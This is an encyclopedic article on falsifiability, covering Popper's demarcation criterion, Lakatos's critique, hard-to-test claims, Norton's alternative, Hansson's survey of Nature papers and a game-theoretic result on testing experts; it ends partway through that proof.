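# Falsifiability and theories that are hard to test

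## What it means for a theory to be falsifiable

A theory, hypothesis or other claim about the world is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) proposed falsifiability as the mark of empirical science in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. The word is now also used in ordinary argument, usually by people who dismiss a theory because they consider it "unfalsifiable". Popper used the idea more narrowly, to identify empirical theories and not to judge whether a theory is true or deserves attention. He also thought that nobody could conclusively prove even a thoroughly falsifiable theory false.

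### Science without induction

The usual account in the 1930s was that science is special because it uses induction, the step from particular observations to a general law. Popper argued in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of the book, that logic does not justify this step. However many white swans a naturalist has seen, the next may be black. One could add a principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but that principle is itself a general claim about the world. If it rests on experience, it needs a further principle of induction, which needs another in turn. David Hume had already seen this problem in the eighteenth century. Popper thought it was just as serious for the weaker claim that all swans are *probably* white, since any principle for assigning the probability needs the same support.

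The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna, wanted to accept only statements that experience could conclusively settle, and to dismiss the rest of philosophy as meaningless. Popper replied that this would rule out physics as well as metaphysics, because a law of nature covers an unlimited number of cases and nobody can check them all.

Popper wanted to distinguish the empirical sciences from mathematics, logic and metaphysics without appealing to induction, a problem he called demarcation. His solution uses an asymmetry between proof and refutation. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. To state this refutation in symbols, we can write T for "all swans are white", C for "this bird is a swan" and P for "this bird is white".

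- If T and C are both true, then P is true.
- P is false.
- So T and C are not both true.
- C is true: the bird really is a swan.
- So T is false.

The first three lines are an instance of *modus tollens*, the rule that from "if A, then B" and "not B" we can infer "not A". It lets us deduce from a statement about one bird that a statement about all of them is false. But from "if A, then B" and "B", we can't infer whether A is true. Seeing a white swan doesn't prove that all swans are white, because we would also expect to see one if only nine in ten were white.

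The line "C is true" looks trivial here. In physics, a long list of auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and background facts takes its place. The theory yields no prediction without them, and if the prediction fails, the error may lie in any of them rather than in the theory.

Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. Falsifiability also comes in degrees. "It will rain here tomorrow before nine" gives a farmer more information than "It will rain here tomorrow" because it could turn out wrong in more ways. In Popper's view, science proceeds by making bold guesses and trying to refute them. He called a theory that survives these tests "corroborated", which describes only its past performance,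 and he denied that passing any number of tests makes a theory true or even probable.

Some readers took falsifiability for a new theory of meaning. Popper called this reading a myth. He wrote that his line between science and non-science runs "inside meaningful language, not around it", and he credited metaphysical ideas such as early atomism with helping science.

### Falsifiable, testable in practice, falsified

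People who call a theory unfalsifiable may mean that it rules nothing out, that nobody can currently make the observation that would count against it, or that no observation would force its supporters to give it up. Popper's criterion concerns only what a theory rules out.

Popper gave the exact definition in *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of the 1934 book. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one statement that describes a particular observable event at a particular place and time, whether or not the event happened. Popper called the statements that contradict a theory its potential falsifiers. In an introduction dated 1982 in *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), he gave the example of a statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between ten and eleven in the morning on 16 May 1934. No such swan stood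 there, but "All swans are white" is still falsifiable because it contradicts that statement and a passer-by could conceivably have seen such a bird. He contrasted this with the claim that all human actions are selfish. If a man gives up his life for a stranger, a defender of the claim will suppose that he had a hidden selfish motive, so no action that anyone could describe conflicts with the claim.

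A claim is testable in practice when someone can make a relevant observation with existing means and soon enough to be useful. Many falsifiable claims are not. If the Earth circles the Sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the course of a year. Finding no shift at all would contradict that. But the real shift is so small that no instrument could detect it until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts. For nearly three centuries, astronomers saw no shift and could not tell whether there was none or it was too small to see. The theory ruled out the same thing throughout that time, but testing it required better telescopes.

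A theory is falsified when scientists accept an observation that it rules out. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom spread the positive charge over the atom's whole volume. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working under Ernest Rutherford, shot alpha particles at very thin gold leaf and found that about one in twenty thousand came back. Rutherford, who had accepted Thomson's model, compared this to firing a fifteen-inch shell at a piece of tissue paper and having it return and hit you. He later proposed an atom with a nucleus. Popper used the case to show how much force a falsification can have, but he noted that a shell bouncing off tissue paper is not logically impossible, so the result did not strictly disprove Thomson's model. Physicists judged that they needed another theory and agreed to treat Thomson's as false. A falsified theory can still be scientific, and Popper considered Bohr's 1913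 model of the atom to be both false and scientific.

Popper accepted the complaint that supporters can always find a way out, and he applied it to every theory. "No conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", wrote Popper (1959) in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, because a defender can always call the experiment unreliable or promise that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. If that is what "unfalsifiable" means, then Newton's mechanics and the claim about swans are unfalsifiable too, and the word no longer distinguishes some theories from others. According to *Falsifiability*, Popper also held that a few stray reports against a theory do not falsify it, and he required an effect that others can reproduce, described by a hypothesis that has passed tests of its own.

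### Einstein against Freud, Adler and Marx

In *Science*, a lecture given at Cambridge in 1953, Popper (1957) traced the idea of falsifiability to Vienna in 1919. Students there were arguing about Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, with whom Popper did social work among working-class children. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler saw confirmation wherever they looked. Popper described to Adler a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience presumably now included the new case as well.

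Popper thought each of those thousand cases had counted as support only because Adler could describe it in his own terms, and Adler could have described any case that way. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can attribute the drowning to repression and the rescue to sublimation, the turning of a drive to some higher use. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one had to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory fits both acts equally well, neither act is evidence for it.

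Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends starlight, so stars close to the Sun should appear slightly displaced away from it. The Sun's glare normally hides these stars, but an astronomer can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph them again at night, and measure the difference. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the displacement in 1919. The riskiness of the prediction struck Popper, because the theory would have failed if the plates had shown no displacement, which is what everybody before Einstein would have expected. He admitted in a footnote that this simplifies matters, since about half the effect follows from the classical theory if one assumes that light behaves like a projectile. The real test was therefore the size of the displacement.

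Popper thought that Marxism, unlike psychoanalysis, began as a science. Marx's early predictions about the coming revolution were testable, and by Popper's account they failed. Marx's followers then made the theory irrefutable, in Popper's view, by reinterpreting both it and the evidence until the two agreed. Popper held that psychoanalysis had never been testable, but he thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* therefore classifies psychoanalysis under his scheme as a pre-science, and reserves "pseudo-science" for astrology and phrenology.

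The drowning example proves less than Popper wanted. He made it up, and it shows that a loose sketch of Freud's theory can accommodate two opposite acts, but it does not show that analysts never made a prediction that could fail. Popper raised a question that is harder to answer in another of the lecture's footnotes, where he asked whether analysts had ever agreed on what response from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself and not merely one diagnosis.

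### The rule against ad hoc rescues

If followers can turn a refutable theory into an irrefutable one, then falsifiability cannot depend only on the logical form of the theory's statements. Popper saw this in 1934 and, in *Falsifiability*, had an imaginary opponent raise the objection by listing four ways to save any theory: add a hypothesis for the purpose, change a definition, dismiss the experimenter as careless or a liar, or doubt the theorist's competence. For example, someone who sees a black swan and says it cannot be a swan, because swans are white by nature, has changed a definition. Popper conceded that logic permits all four, but proposed a rule of conduct that scientists should accept a new auxiliary assumption only if adding it makes the system rule out more than it did before.

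Popper's model of a good addition to a theory was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can occupy the same state. An ad hoc rescue is a change made only to absorb a failed prediction, with no independent support and no new testable consequence. Redefining "swan" to exclude black birds is an example. Saying that the bird is black because it has soot on it also saves the theory, but anyone can test that claim by washing the bird. Popper also accepted small assumptions about single events, such as the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

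The rule is in slight tension with the criterion. In 1934 Popper wrote that one can ask whether a theory is empirical only with reference to the methods people apply to it, but in 1982 he insisted that falsifiability is "a purely logical affair". The two remarks are compatible, because *Falsifiability* divides the requirement into a logical criterion, which is definite, and a demand about method, which Popper admitted he could hardly make precise. But his verdict on later Marxism relies on the demand about method. Deciding whether a revision repairs a theory or only rescues it from refutation often takes judgement that the logical criterion does not supply.

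### Dogmatic, naive and sophisticated falsificationism

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought that Popper had conflated two philosophies and that his commentators had invented a third. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) attributed the three philosophies to authors he called Popper0, Popper1 and Popper2. They correspond to what he later called dogmatic, naive and sophisticated falsificationism.

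Dogmatic falsificationism holds that science cannot prove theories but can disprove them with certainty, because observation supplies facts beyond doubt. In the enlarged 1970 version of the paper, Lakatos argued against this view using Galileo's reports of mountains on the Moon, which contradicted the old doctrine that heavenly bodies are perfect spheres. Those reports depended on the reliability of Galileo's telescope and the optical theory behind it, and his contemporaries disputed both. A few of Popper's sentences sound dogmatic out of context, such as the one in the Cambridge lecture that if the predicted effect is definitely absent "the theory is simply refuted". But Popper did not hold the dogmatic position, since he flatly denied that anyone can produce a conclusive disproof. Lakatos agreed, and said that A. J. Ayer and other commentators had invented the dogmatic Popper, whom he called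 Popper0.

Naive falsificationism is the view that some specified observation must be able to refute a theory, and that scientists must drop the theory once somebody makes that observation. Its supporters know that observations are fallible, so they agree on which reports to accept and then reject any theory that conflicts with them. Several of Popper's statements fit this view. Lakatos quoted his remark that "we regard an inter-subjectively testable falsification as final", provided others have tested it well, and his rule that scientists may drop a proven hypothesis only for a good reason, such as the falsification of one of its consequences. In his Cambridge lecture, Popper also demanded criteria of refutation fixed in advance. Lakatos cited this demand in his account of the dogmatic view, but it fits naive falsificationism because it requires the parties to agree on what will count as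 a refutation, without claiming that the result is certain.

Lakatos objected that refuting a theory and rejecting it are separate acts. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory does not predict. Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein's could replace it.

Sophisticated falsificationism therefore compares theories with one another. A new theory beats an old one if it rules out more and some of its extra predictions come true. Until there is such a theory, scientists may keep the one they have despite its failures. The label "scientific" or "unscientific" applies to a whole series of theories with shared central claims, which Lakatos called a research programme. Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions fits this view, since he wanted scientists to treat a theory with any added assumption as a new system and ask whether it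 was an advance. Popper also remarked in 1940, in a passage Lakatos quoted, that sticking to a theory as long as possible is "of considerable significance", because otherwise nobody would find out how strong it is. In 1982 he added that scientists usually do not accept a falsification until someone has proposed a better theory. Lakatos did not claim to have found the complete position in Popper. In the position he called Popper2, scientists accept theories for the right reasons but still reject them on refutation alone. Lakatos himself added the principle that nobody should eliminate a theory before accepting a better one.

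Popper disliked being divided into numbered versions. In his 1982 introduction, he blames the whole scheme on a failure to distinguish "falsifiable in principle" from "conclusively falsifiable". That distinction is a good answer to anyone who takes him for a dogmatist, but it doesn't answer the charge of naivety. That charge concerns what scientists should do *after* they have accepted a falsification, and he had written that an accepted falsification is, in general, final.

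### The demand in its everyday form

Outside philosophy, the naive view survives as a challenge to a theory's supporters to say what would prove them wrong or accept that the theory is not science. Popper came close to making this challenge himself when he wrote in 1982 that anyone who presents a theory as empirical science must be able to specify conditions under which he would regard it as falsified. But he was asking only for "at least some potential falsifiers", whereas people who make the everyday challenge usually also want a promise to give up the theory after one bad result.

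Asking what would show a prediction to be wrong is an easy way to catch people predicting things so vaguely that they can hardly fail, which Popper called a soothsayer's trick. Suppose a forecaster announces that the economy faces a difficult year, and a listener asks what would show this to be wrong. The forecaster might answer that unemployment below five per cent in every month would, which makes clear what the forecast was. But if the forecaster only talks about how complicated economies are, the listener has some reason to suspect that the forecast never excluded anything, and that any sort of year would have seemed to confirm it.

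It also matters when a theory's supporters say what would count against it. Once they know the result, they can decide that the theory predicted it, and they may do so in good faith, as Adler probably did. But if he had written down beforehand which kinds of behaviour would conflict with his theory, the thousand-and-first child could have counted for or against it. Popper therefore wanted criteria of refutation to be agreed on and "laid down beforehand". Such an agreement also constrains critics, because someone who has accepted a test as fair cannot easily call it trivial when the theory passes.

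## Respectable claims that no single observation could refute

No single observation could refute the claim that there is life beyond Earth. If a probe finds nothing on Mars, there may still be bacteria on one of Jupiter's moons or in another galaxy. But one well-checked sample of alien bacteria would prove the claim, and few people think the search is unscientific. Several other kinds of claim also can't be refuted by a single observation, and Popper knew about most of them.

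### Existence claims

Popper regarded a law of nature as a prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, restates the law of conservation of energy as "There is no perpetual motion machine". One working machine would refute the law and prove the opposite claim, that such a machine exists somewhere. But no number of failed machines could refute the opposite claim. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) called such claims, which name no place or time, strictly existential and classed them as metaphysical.

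In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025), the philosopher of science John Norton builds on a complaint by the logician Carl Hempel to describe some awkward results of using falsifiability to define science. "All electrons have spin one half" is falsifiable, but its negation, "There is an electron that does not have spin one half," is not. By this criterion, a physicist who wonders whether the first claim is false is apparently no longer doing science. Falsifiable claims can also have unfalsifiable consequences. Nineteenth-century astronomers tried to explain Mercury's odd motion by the pull of a hidden planet, Vulcan, and the proposal failed when nobody could find the planet. But the proposal also implied that Newton's theory can account for Mercury's motion in some way, which no number of failed attempts could refute.

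An existence claim becomes falsifiable if it says where and when to look, as in "There are bacteria in this sample of Martian soil". Popper also answered that an existence claim may add to what a larger theory rules out, in which case the whole theory, including the existence claim, counts as scientific. In the comments on Salto Sobrius' *Forget About Falsification* (2006), a blog post by an archaeologist, one reader objected that nobody could ever refute "There are planets around other stars". Another replied that Popper was concerned with explanatory theories, such as the theory of how planets form, which leads us to expect planets elsewhere. That reply works for planets because the theory has other consequences that astronomers can check. It helps less with life elsewhere, since nobody has a well-tested theory of how often life begins.

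Norton's own example is an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen. Nobody can search the whole universe for it, but chemists don't take it seriously because an element's place in the periodic table depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, and nitrogen has seven and oxygen eight. Norton concludes that evidence can count heavily against an existence claim without strictly refuting it. A follower of Popper can reply that atomic theory rules out the element and is itself falsifiable. Either way, the case against the element comes from a theory with many successes, and someone who asked only what observation could refute the existence claim would miss it.

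Some claims are implicitly existence claims. Cosmologists, for example, assume that there is a scale above which the universe is roughly uniform. Norton notes that if space is infinite, a defender of this assumption can answer any observed irregularity by saying that the scale wasn't large enough. The assumption becomes falsifiable only if someone specifies the scale.

### Probability statements

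No run of tosses contradicts the claim that a coin is fair. A fair coin will land heads a hundred times in a row about once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. In 1934 Popper took the probability of heads to be its frequency in an endless series of tosses, and any finite run, however lopsided, could be the start of a series that evens out later. He admitted that this looked like "an almost insuperable objection" to his views, because so much of science relies on probability statements.

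Popper answered with a rule of method. In his account, physicists never explain an effect that they can reproduce as an accumulation of accidents. They treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis had ruled them out, and they regard a hypothesis that keeps running into such results as "practically falsified". For a coin, the procedure could go like this:

- If the coin is fair, the chance that 1,000 tosses give fewer than 400 or more than 600 heads is less than one in a billion.
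- Before tossing, the investigators agree to treat any result outside that range as conflicting with the hypothesis that the coin is fair.
- They toss the coin 1,000 times and get 650 heads.
- Other people repeat the trial and also get about 650, so everyone rejects the hypothesis.

The investigators have to choose the range first because every result is improbable when described in enough detail. Any exact sequence of 1,000 heads and tails from a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, so a rule of rejecting the hypothesis whenever something very improbable happened would reject it for every coin. Repeating the test can also strengthen the evidence. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about once in 35 trials, so one such result is weak grounds for suspicion, but the chance of getting it in five trials in a row is only about 1 in 54 million.

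Popper adopted the rule because unlimited appeals to chance could explain any regularity. Someone could say that the planets follow no law and just happen to have moved in ellipses so far. That claim is logically possible, but an astronomer couldn't use it to predict where a planet will be tomorrow.

The rule is sensible, and statisticians use similar ones, but it creates problems for Popper. The threshold is a choice, and anyone who tests enough fair coins will eventually reject one. Logic alone also does not make probability statements falsifiable, because scientists must first adopt such a rule. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who is sympathetic to Popper, wrote in Error Statistics' *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that the criterion as people usually understand it is "both too strong and too weak". It is too strong because the most impressive theories are not deductively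 falsifiable, and too weak because any crazy theory would count as scientific once someone found it false.

### Tests that lie far off

Popper's criterion allows for theories that must wait a long time to be tested, as the case of Copernicus and the shift of the stars showed, but atomism is a harder case. For most of its history, its supporters held that atoms exist but are far too small to detect, and Norton says that this made the theory unfalsifiable. In his view, it was a plausible speculation without significant support until evidence arrived in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He thinks this weakness was a proper concern, but that it would have been "ham-fisted" to class atoms with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century séances.

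Popper could agree that early atomism was respectable, since he valued it as metaphysics. But by his criterion, claims about undetectable atoms and claims about undetectable spirits are both non-scientific. Someone in 1750 deciding which to investigate would have needed another standard.

Some theories need time because they are unfinished. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci points out in *Pseudoscience* (2013) that Copernicus's system, with its circular orbits, fit the data in 1543 no better than the Ptolemaic system it was meant to replace. Kepler published his version with ellipses in 1609. An astronomer following the naive rule of falsification would have dropped the theory at its first conflict with the data.

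In a 2019 post on her blog, Backreaction, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder declined to set a deadline for scientists to produce predictions, because any deadline would be arbitrary, but she would end a line of research whose practitioners weren't even trying to produce them. String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, makes predictions, but no experiment in the foreseeable future can check them. She thinks such predictions are worth having, since nobody knows what future technology will allow, but she regards detailed designs for futuristic detectors as science fiction.

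Hossenfelder also denies that falsifiability is enough. "Dark matter", for example, predicts nothing until someone specifies a model of the particles. Physicists can produce many such models, all with different predictions, and she thinks producing more is then a waste of time.

These are mostly rules for deciding how researchers should use their time. They don't measure how likely string theory is to be true, and anyone who has to act on a claim before it can be tested, such as a forecast that reaches decades ahead, needs another way to judge it.

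### Consequences nobody can observe

Hossenfelder holds that a hypothesis must be falsifiable, but not every part of it has to be. Some models of the early universe make predictions that astronomers can check, and also seem to imply infinitely many other universes that nobody can observe. She thinks such a model can still be a good theory, but she would keep debates about the other universes out of scientific research and leave them to "philosophers or priests".

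A reader of Hossenfelder's blog, Backreaction, compared other universes to the inside of a black hole, which general relativity describes although no signal can get out. Hossenfelder rejected the comparison because someone could fall into a black hole and look, even if they couldn't come back and tell us. She also expects that the inside will not stay disconnected from the rest of the universe, because black holes evaporate.

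Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, goes further in Read the Sequences' *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He thinks we should believe in some things we can never observe. Suppose we send a photon out towards empty space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can affect us. It would be silly to conclude that the photon vanishes at that moment, which would violate conservation of energy. Yudkowsky calls the photon an "implied invisible" because its survival follows from laws that people have tested elsewhere. If we believed for no particular reason that it had hit a speck of dust, the collision would be an "additional invisible".

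A little probability shows the difference. Let L stand for the laws and E for the claim that the photon still exists:

P(L and E) = P(L) × P(E, given L)

Since the laws imply E, the probability of E given the laws is 1, and believing in the photon takes no more faith than believing in the laws. But if, given the laws, the chance that a speck of dust got in the way is one in a thousand, the laws and the dust together are a thousand times less probable than the laws alone.

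Yudkowsky also gives a case where the answer would matter. A spaceship could set out to found a colony so distant that no message from it would ever reach us. Anyone deciding whether to launch it would want to know whether the colonists would go on existing, but no experiment could test this.

The argument is only as good as the evidence that the laws hold where nobody has tested them. Conservation of energy has passed so many tests that we can be fairly confident about the photon. Models that imply other universes have much weaker support, and those universes can't be better supported than the models. The physicist Sean Carroll says in *Beyond Falsifiability* that we should evaluate these models exactly as we evaluate any others, by inference to the best explanation of what we observe. But Norton thinks that proposals for parallel universes that never affect ours are not responsible empirical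 science, though he would perhaps keep them as speculations in case they become useful.

### Theories that make the same predictions

Suppose a creationist says that Satan buried the dinosaur fossils to deceive us, and arranged them exactly as they would lie if dinosaurs had lived. We couldn't distinguish this theory from ordinary palaeontology by digging. In *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that if we call the Satan theory pseudoscience because no test separates the two, we have to say the same of palaeontology. He adds that we can't refuse to consider deception, because archaeologists often investigate hoaxes such as Piltdown Man. He thinks we prefer the dinosaur theory because it is more elegant and requires fewer other strange things to be true, though he admits he has no rigorous definition of simplicity.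 Hossenfelder reached a similar conclusion in Backreaction (2017) about the theory that the world was created 10,000 years ago with the fossils already in place. She objected that it was useless as an explanation of the fossils, not that it was impossible to refute.

In a sequel, Slate Star Codex's *More Intuition-Building On Non-Empirical Science* (2019), Alexander imagines a country whose chemists believe that an acid and a base produce salt, water and a supernova too far away for anyone to see. A visitor suggests leaving out the supernova, and the chemists complain that this changes none of their predictions.

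Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions would have stopped them from adding the supernova, because the supernova doesn't rule out any further observation. But the rule covers only additions, and the supernova is already in their textbooks. Yudkowsky makes this point in Read the Sequences' *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable* with an imagined history in which the Church funds physics and the accepted theory of electromagnetism includes angels who push the particles around. A newcomer who proposes keeping the equations and dropping the angels is told that his theory predicts nothing new. Yudkowsky thinks that it shouldn't matter which theory people happened to invent first, and that we should reject useless complications even when they are old.

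It isn't obvious how to measure a theory's complexity. Alexander also imagines palaeontologists who prefer the Devil because he is one entity and there were billions of dinosaurs. Yudkowsky prefers to measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would simulate the theory. Describing a billion galaxies takes hardly any more code than describing one, whereas extra laws do require more code. Each added bit halves the theory's probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and a hundred bits reduce it by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Popper equated simplicity with falsifiability, but that can't help here, because theories that rule out the same observations are equally falsifiable.

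In practice nobody can write the program for palaeontology or for Satan, so people have to judge which is simpler. That is easy for dinosaurs but harder for quantum mechanics. Alexander and Yudkowsky favour the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, over the view that an extra process destroys all the outcomes but one. They consider the extra process as useless as the angels. But Yudkowsky acknowledges the objection that the many-worlds view still has to explain where the probabilities of quantum mechanics come from. If it needs an extra law for that, its advantage in simplicity shrinks or disappears.

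In *The Knowledge Machine*, the philosopher Michael Strevens defends keeping this sort of reasoning out of scientific journals. He thinks banning appeals to beauty from official argument helps turn ordinary people into tireless testers of theories. Alexander's best counterexample comes from Egyptology. Most archaeologists think Pharaoh Khafre built the Sphinx, a respectable minority think Khufu did, and a few cranks credit Atlantis. The evidence that would settle the matter may be lost for good. If scientists could judge only between testable alternatives, they would have no opinion on whether Khafre or Atlantis built it. Strevens and Alexander may both be right, since what a scientist should believe is a different question from what a journal should print.

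### Norton's alternative

Norton thinks falsifiability is the wrong criterion. In his view, good science differs from bad in the degree to which evidence supports it. Falsifiability is also too easy to achieve. Two nineteenth-century authors, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason, described the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre and a wall of ice around the rim. The southern tips of Africa and South America would be much further apart on such a disc than on a globe, so sailors could refute the theory by crossing between them. If being falsifiable makes a theory scientific, even after it has been refuted, then the flat Earth theory is as scientific as Newton's physics. For Norton, the difference is that the evidence available at the time supported Newton's theory, while the flat Earth theory contradicted centuries of evidence.

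The United States National Academy of Sciences had trouble applying the falsifiability criterion. In 1999 it said that nobody could meaningfully test creation science. Supporters of intelligent design, a later form of creationism, responded that scientists could test their claim by describing how the rotating tail of a bacterium could realistically have evolved from something simpler. In 2008 the Academy described such a path and so, as Norton says, treated the claim as falsifiable after all. He also thinks that the Academy's insistence on testability distorted its case for evolution. The Academy gave great prominence to Tiktaalik, a fossil that biologists had predicted, although most of the evidence for evolution consists of fossils and other traces that biologists interpreted after finding them.

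Popper's defenders can reply that he never said falsifiable theories were good ones, and that flat-earthers are unscientific in how they treat contrary evidence, even if their theory is falsifiable. That is fair, but it makes "scientific" a much weaker compliment than most people take it to be. The difference between a falsifiable theory and a good one also matters for psychoanalysis. Norton cites a long study by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who argued that Freud's theories are testable and have failed their tests. If Grünbaum was right, Popper was wrong to criticize psychoanalysis as unfalsifiable.

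Norton's own standard is hard to apply, because judging the strength of evidence takes detailed knowledge of a field, and experts can disagree for decades, as they did over continental drift. It also relies on induction, which Popper thought nobody could justify. Norton believes he can answer Hume by basing inductive inferences on the facts of each subject instead of on universal rules, but philosophers have long been proposing answers to Hume. Popper's position creates a problem for anyone who has to rely on a theory's predictions, such as an engineer building a bridge. As Norton recounts, Wesley Salmon objected that if corroboration is only a record of how a theory has done so far, it gives no reason to rely on the theory's next prediction.

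Norton still finds a use for the everyday challenge that a theory is unfalsifiable. Unfalsifiability can be a sign either that no evidence can bear on the theory or that its supporters are evading evidence they already have. He would then investigate which is true.

### Hansson's count of papers in Nature

Popper also recommended that scientists work by proposing a hypothesis and trying to refute it. In "Falsificationism Falsified" (2006), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson checked how often researchers do this. His sample was the 70 papers that the journal Nature published in 2000 as "articles", its most prestigious category. He sorted them by whether each paper tested a hypothesis, whether the hypothesis was easier to falsify than to verify, and whether the researchers had falsified it.

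Berezow (2016) reports in *Falsification* that 49 of 70 papers had no hypothesis because the researchers wanted to find something out, such as the structure of a protein or the sequence of a gene. Of the other 21, two tested a hypothesis that was easier to falsify than to verify, and one of those falsified it. Hansson concluded that only one of the 70 papers fitted Popper's recipe.

Berezow describes the two hypotheses as the only ones that were "easily falsifiable", which makes the result sound more damning than it is. Salto Sobrius reports that 17 of the papers (24 per cent) had a hypothesis that the researchers could have tried to falsify, and that about half of these would have given equally conclusive knowledge whichever way the result went. Hansson left those out because he was looking for hypotheses that favoured refutation. Even so, 49 papers had no hypothesis, which is good evidence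 that a lot of respected research doesn't start with a bold guess.

The mathematician Ulf Persson objected in *Is Falsification Falsifiable?* (2016) that Hansson had read Popper too literally, and that on other readings of Popper the same papers comply fully with falsification. But if a sympathetic reader can describe any paper as an attempted refutation, then Popper's account of how scientists work is compatible with anything they do.

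Popper gives a better defence in his 1959 preface. He says that we should try as hard as we can to overthrow our own solutions, that few of us do, and that other people will "supply the criticism for us". On that view, the refutations should mostly appear in other people's later papers, where Hansson didn't look. For example, in one of the Nature papers he cited, Jan Hendrik Schön and two colleagues reported superconductivity at 52 kelvin in a form of carbon. Other laboratories could not reproduce Schön's results, an inquiry found that he had fabricated data, and Nature retracted the paper in 2003.

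As Salto Sobrius notes, the count also doesn't undermine falsifiability as a mark of empirical claims, because a gene sequence can be wrong whether or not anyone set out to refute it. The count can't settle how scientists ought to work either. If Popper is advising them to try harder to refute their own ideas, finding that they seldom do so is no objection. The count is evidence against the stronger claim that science *succeeds* by following his method, provided that papers in Nature are a fair sample of successful science. To find out whether his advice would improve science, someone would have to compare groups of researchers who follow it with similar groups who don't.

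## Whether demanding falsifiable theories exposes ignorant experts

Someone who hires an expert in a field she doesn't understand can't judge his theory by its content. She might instead follow Popper by insisting on a falsifiable theory and fining the expert if the data refute it. In *Falsifiability* (2011), the economists Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni proved that such a contract doesn't deter experts who are only guessing. An expert who knows nothing about the subject can still expect to profit from the contract, however large the fine.

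### The contract

Olszewski and Sandroni call the client Alice and the expert Bob. In every period, Alice observes one of a fixed number of possible outcomes, such as rain or no rain. In their model, a theory is a rule that uses the outcomes so far to give the probability of each possible next outcome. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any longer sequence. For example, a theory that puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent every day, regardless of earlier weather, gives two wet days in a row a probability of 9 per cent.

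A theory counts as falsifiable here if, after every finite run of data, it gives some continuation a probability of zero. This is stricter than Popper's definition, because a theory that rules out one event on the first day and nothing afterwards doesn't qualify. The 30 per cent theory doesn't qualify either, since it rules out nothing.

Under the contract, Bob gives Alice a falsifiable theory before any data come in, and he can't revise it later. Alice pays him an amount *u*, but fines him *d* if she ever observes a sequence that his theory ruled out. If he declines the contract, he gets nothing.

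Alice can't tell whether Bob knows the true probabilities or has no idea. If he has no idea, he can't work out his chance of being fined, so Olszewski and Sandroni assume that he judges any plan by his expected payoff under the data that would be worst for him. If he picks a theory and announces it, the worst case is that the data refute it, and he then loses money if the fine is larger than the pay. An ignorant Bob therefore seems to have to decline.

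The other assumptions favour Alice too. She can keep collecting data and testing for ever, and she can set the fine as high as she likes. Olszewski and Sandroni don't consider these assumptions realistic, but if Bob can profit even on these terms, he can also profit on terms less favourable to Alice.

### Choosing a theory at random

Bob's way out is to let chance pick the theory. A small finite illustration, much simpler than the theorem, shows how this works. Suppose Alice is going to make ten yes-or-no observations, which can come out in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different sequences. Bob tosses a coin ten times and writes down the result. He then announces that this exact sequence will not occur and that the other 1,023 are equally likely. One possible sequence would refute him, so his theory is falsifiable in Popper's sense. But whatever Alice observes, the chance that Bob happened to write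 down that very sequence is 1 in 1,024. If she pays £1 and the fine is £1,000, his expected payoff is:

£1 − (£1,000 × 1/1,024) ≈ £0.02

The worst case no longer deters Bob, because every sequence is equally bad for him. His odds come from his own coin, so he doesn't need to know anything about the world, as long as the data don't depend on what he announces. Alice could double the fine to £2,000, but an eleventh observation would put him back in profit. Extra data help him because they give him more sequences to choose from.

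Olszewski and Sandroni's proof extends the trick to data that never stop:

1. Bob divides the future into consecutive blocks, each longer than the one before.
2. For each block he draws one sequence of that length at random.
3. He starts from the theory that all outcomes are always equally likely, and alters it so that none of the drawn sequences can occur in its own block.
4. The new theory is falsifiable in the strict sense, because after any finite run of data there are later blocks, each with a forbidden sequence.
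5. Whatever the data turn out to be, his chance of ever being refuted is no more than the sum of the chances for the separate blocks. With yes-or-no data and blocks of 11, 12, 13 and so on, this is 1/2,048 + 1/4,096 + 1/8,192 + … = 1/1,024.
6. By starting with longer blocks, he can make the total as small as he likes. Once it is below *u*/*d*, he expects a profit.

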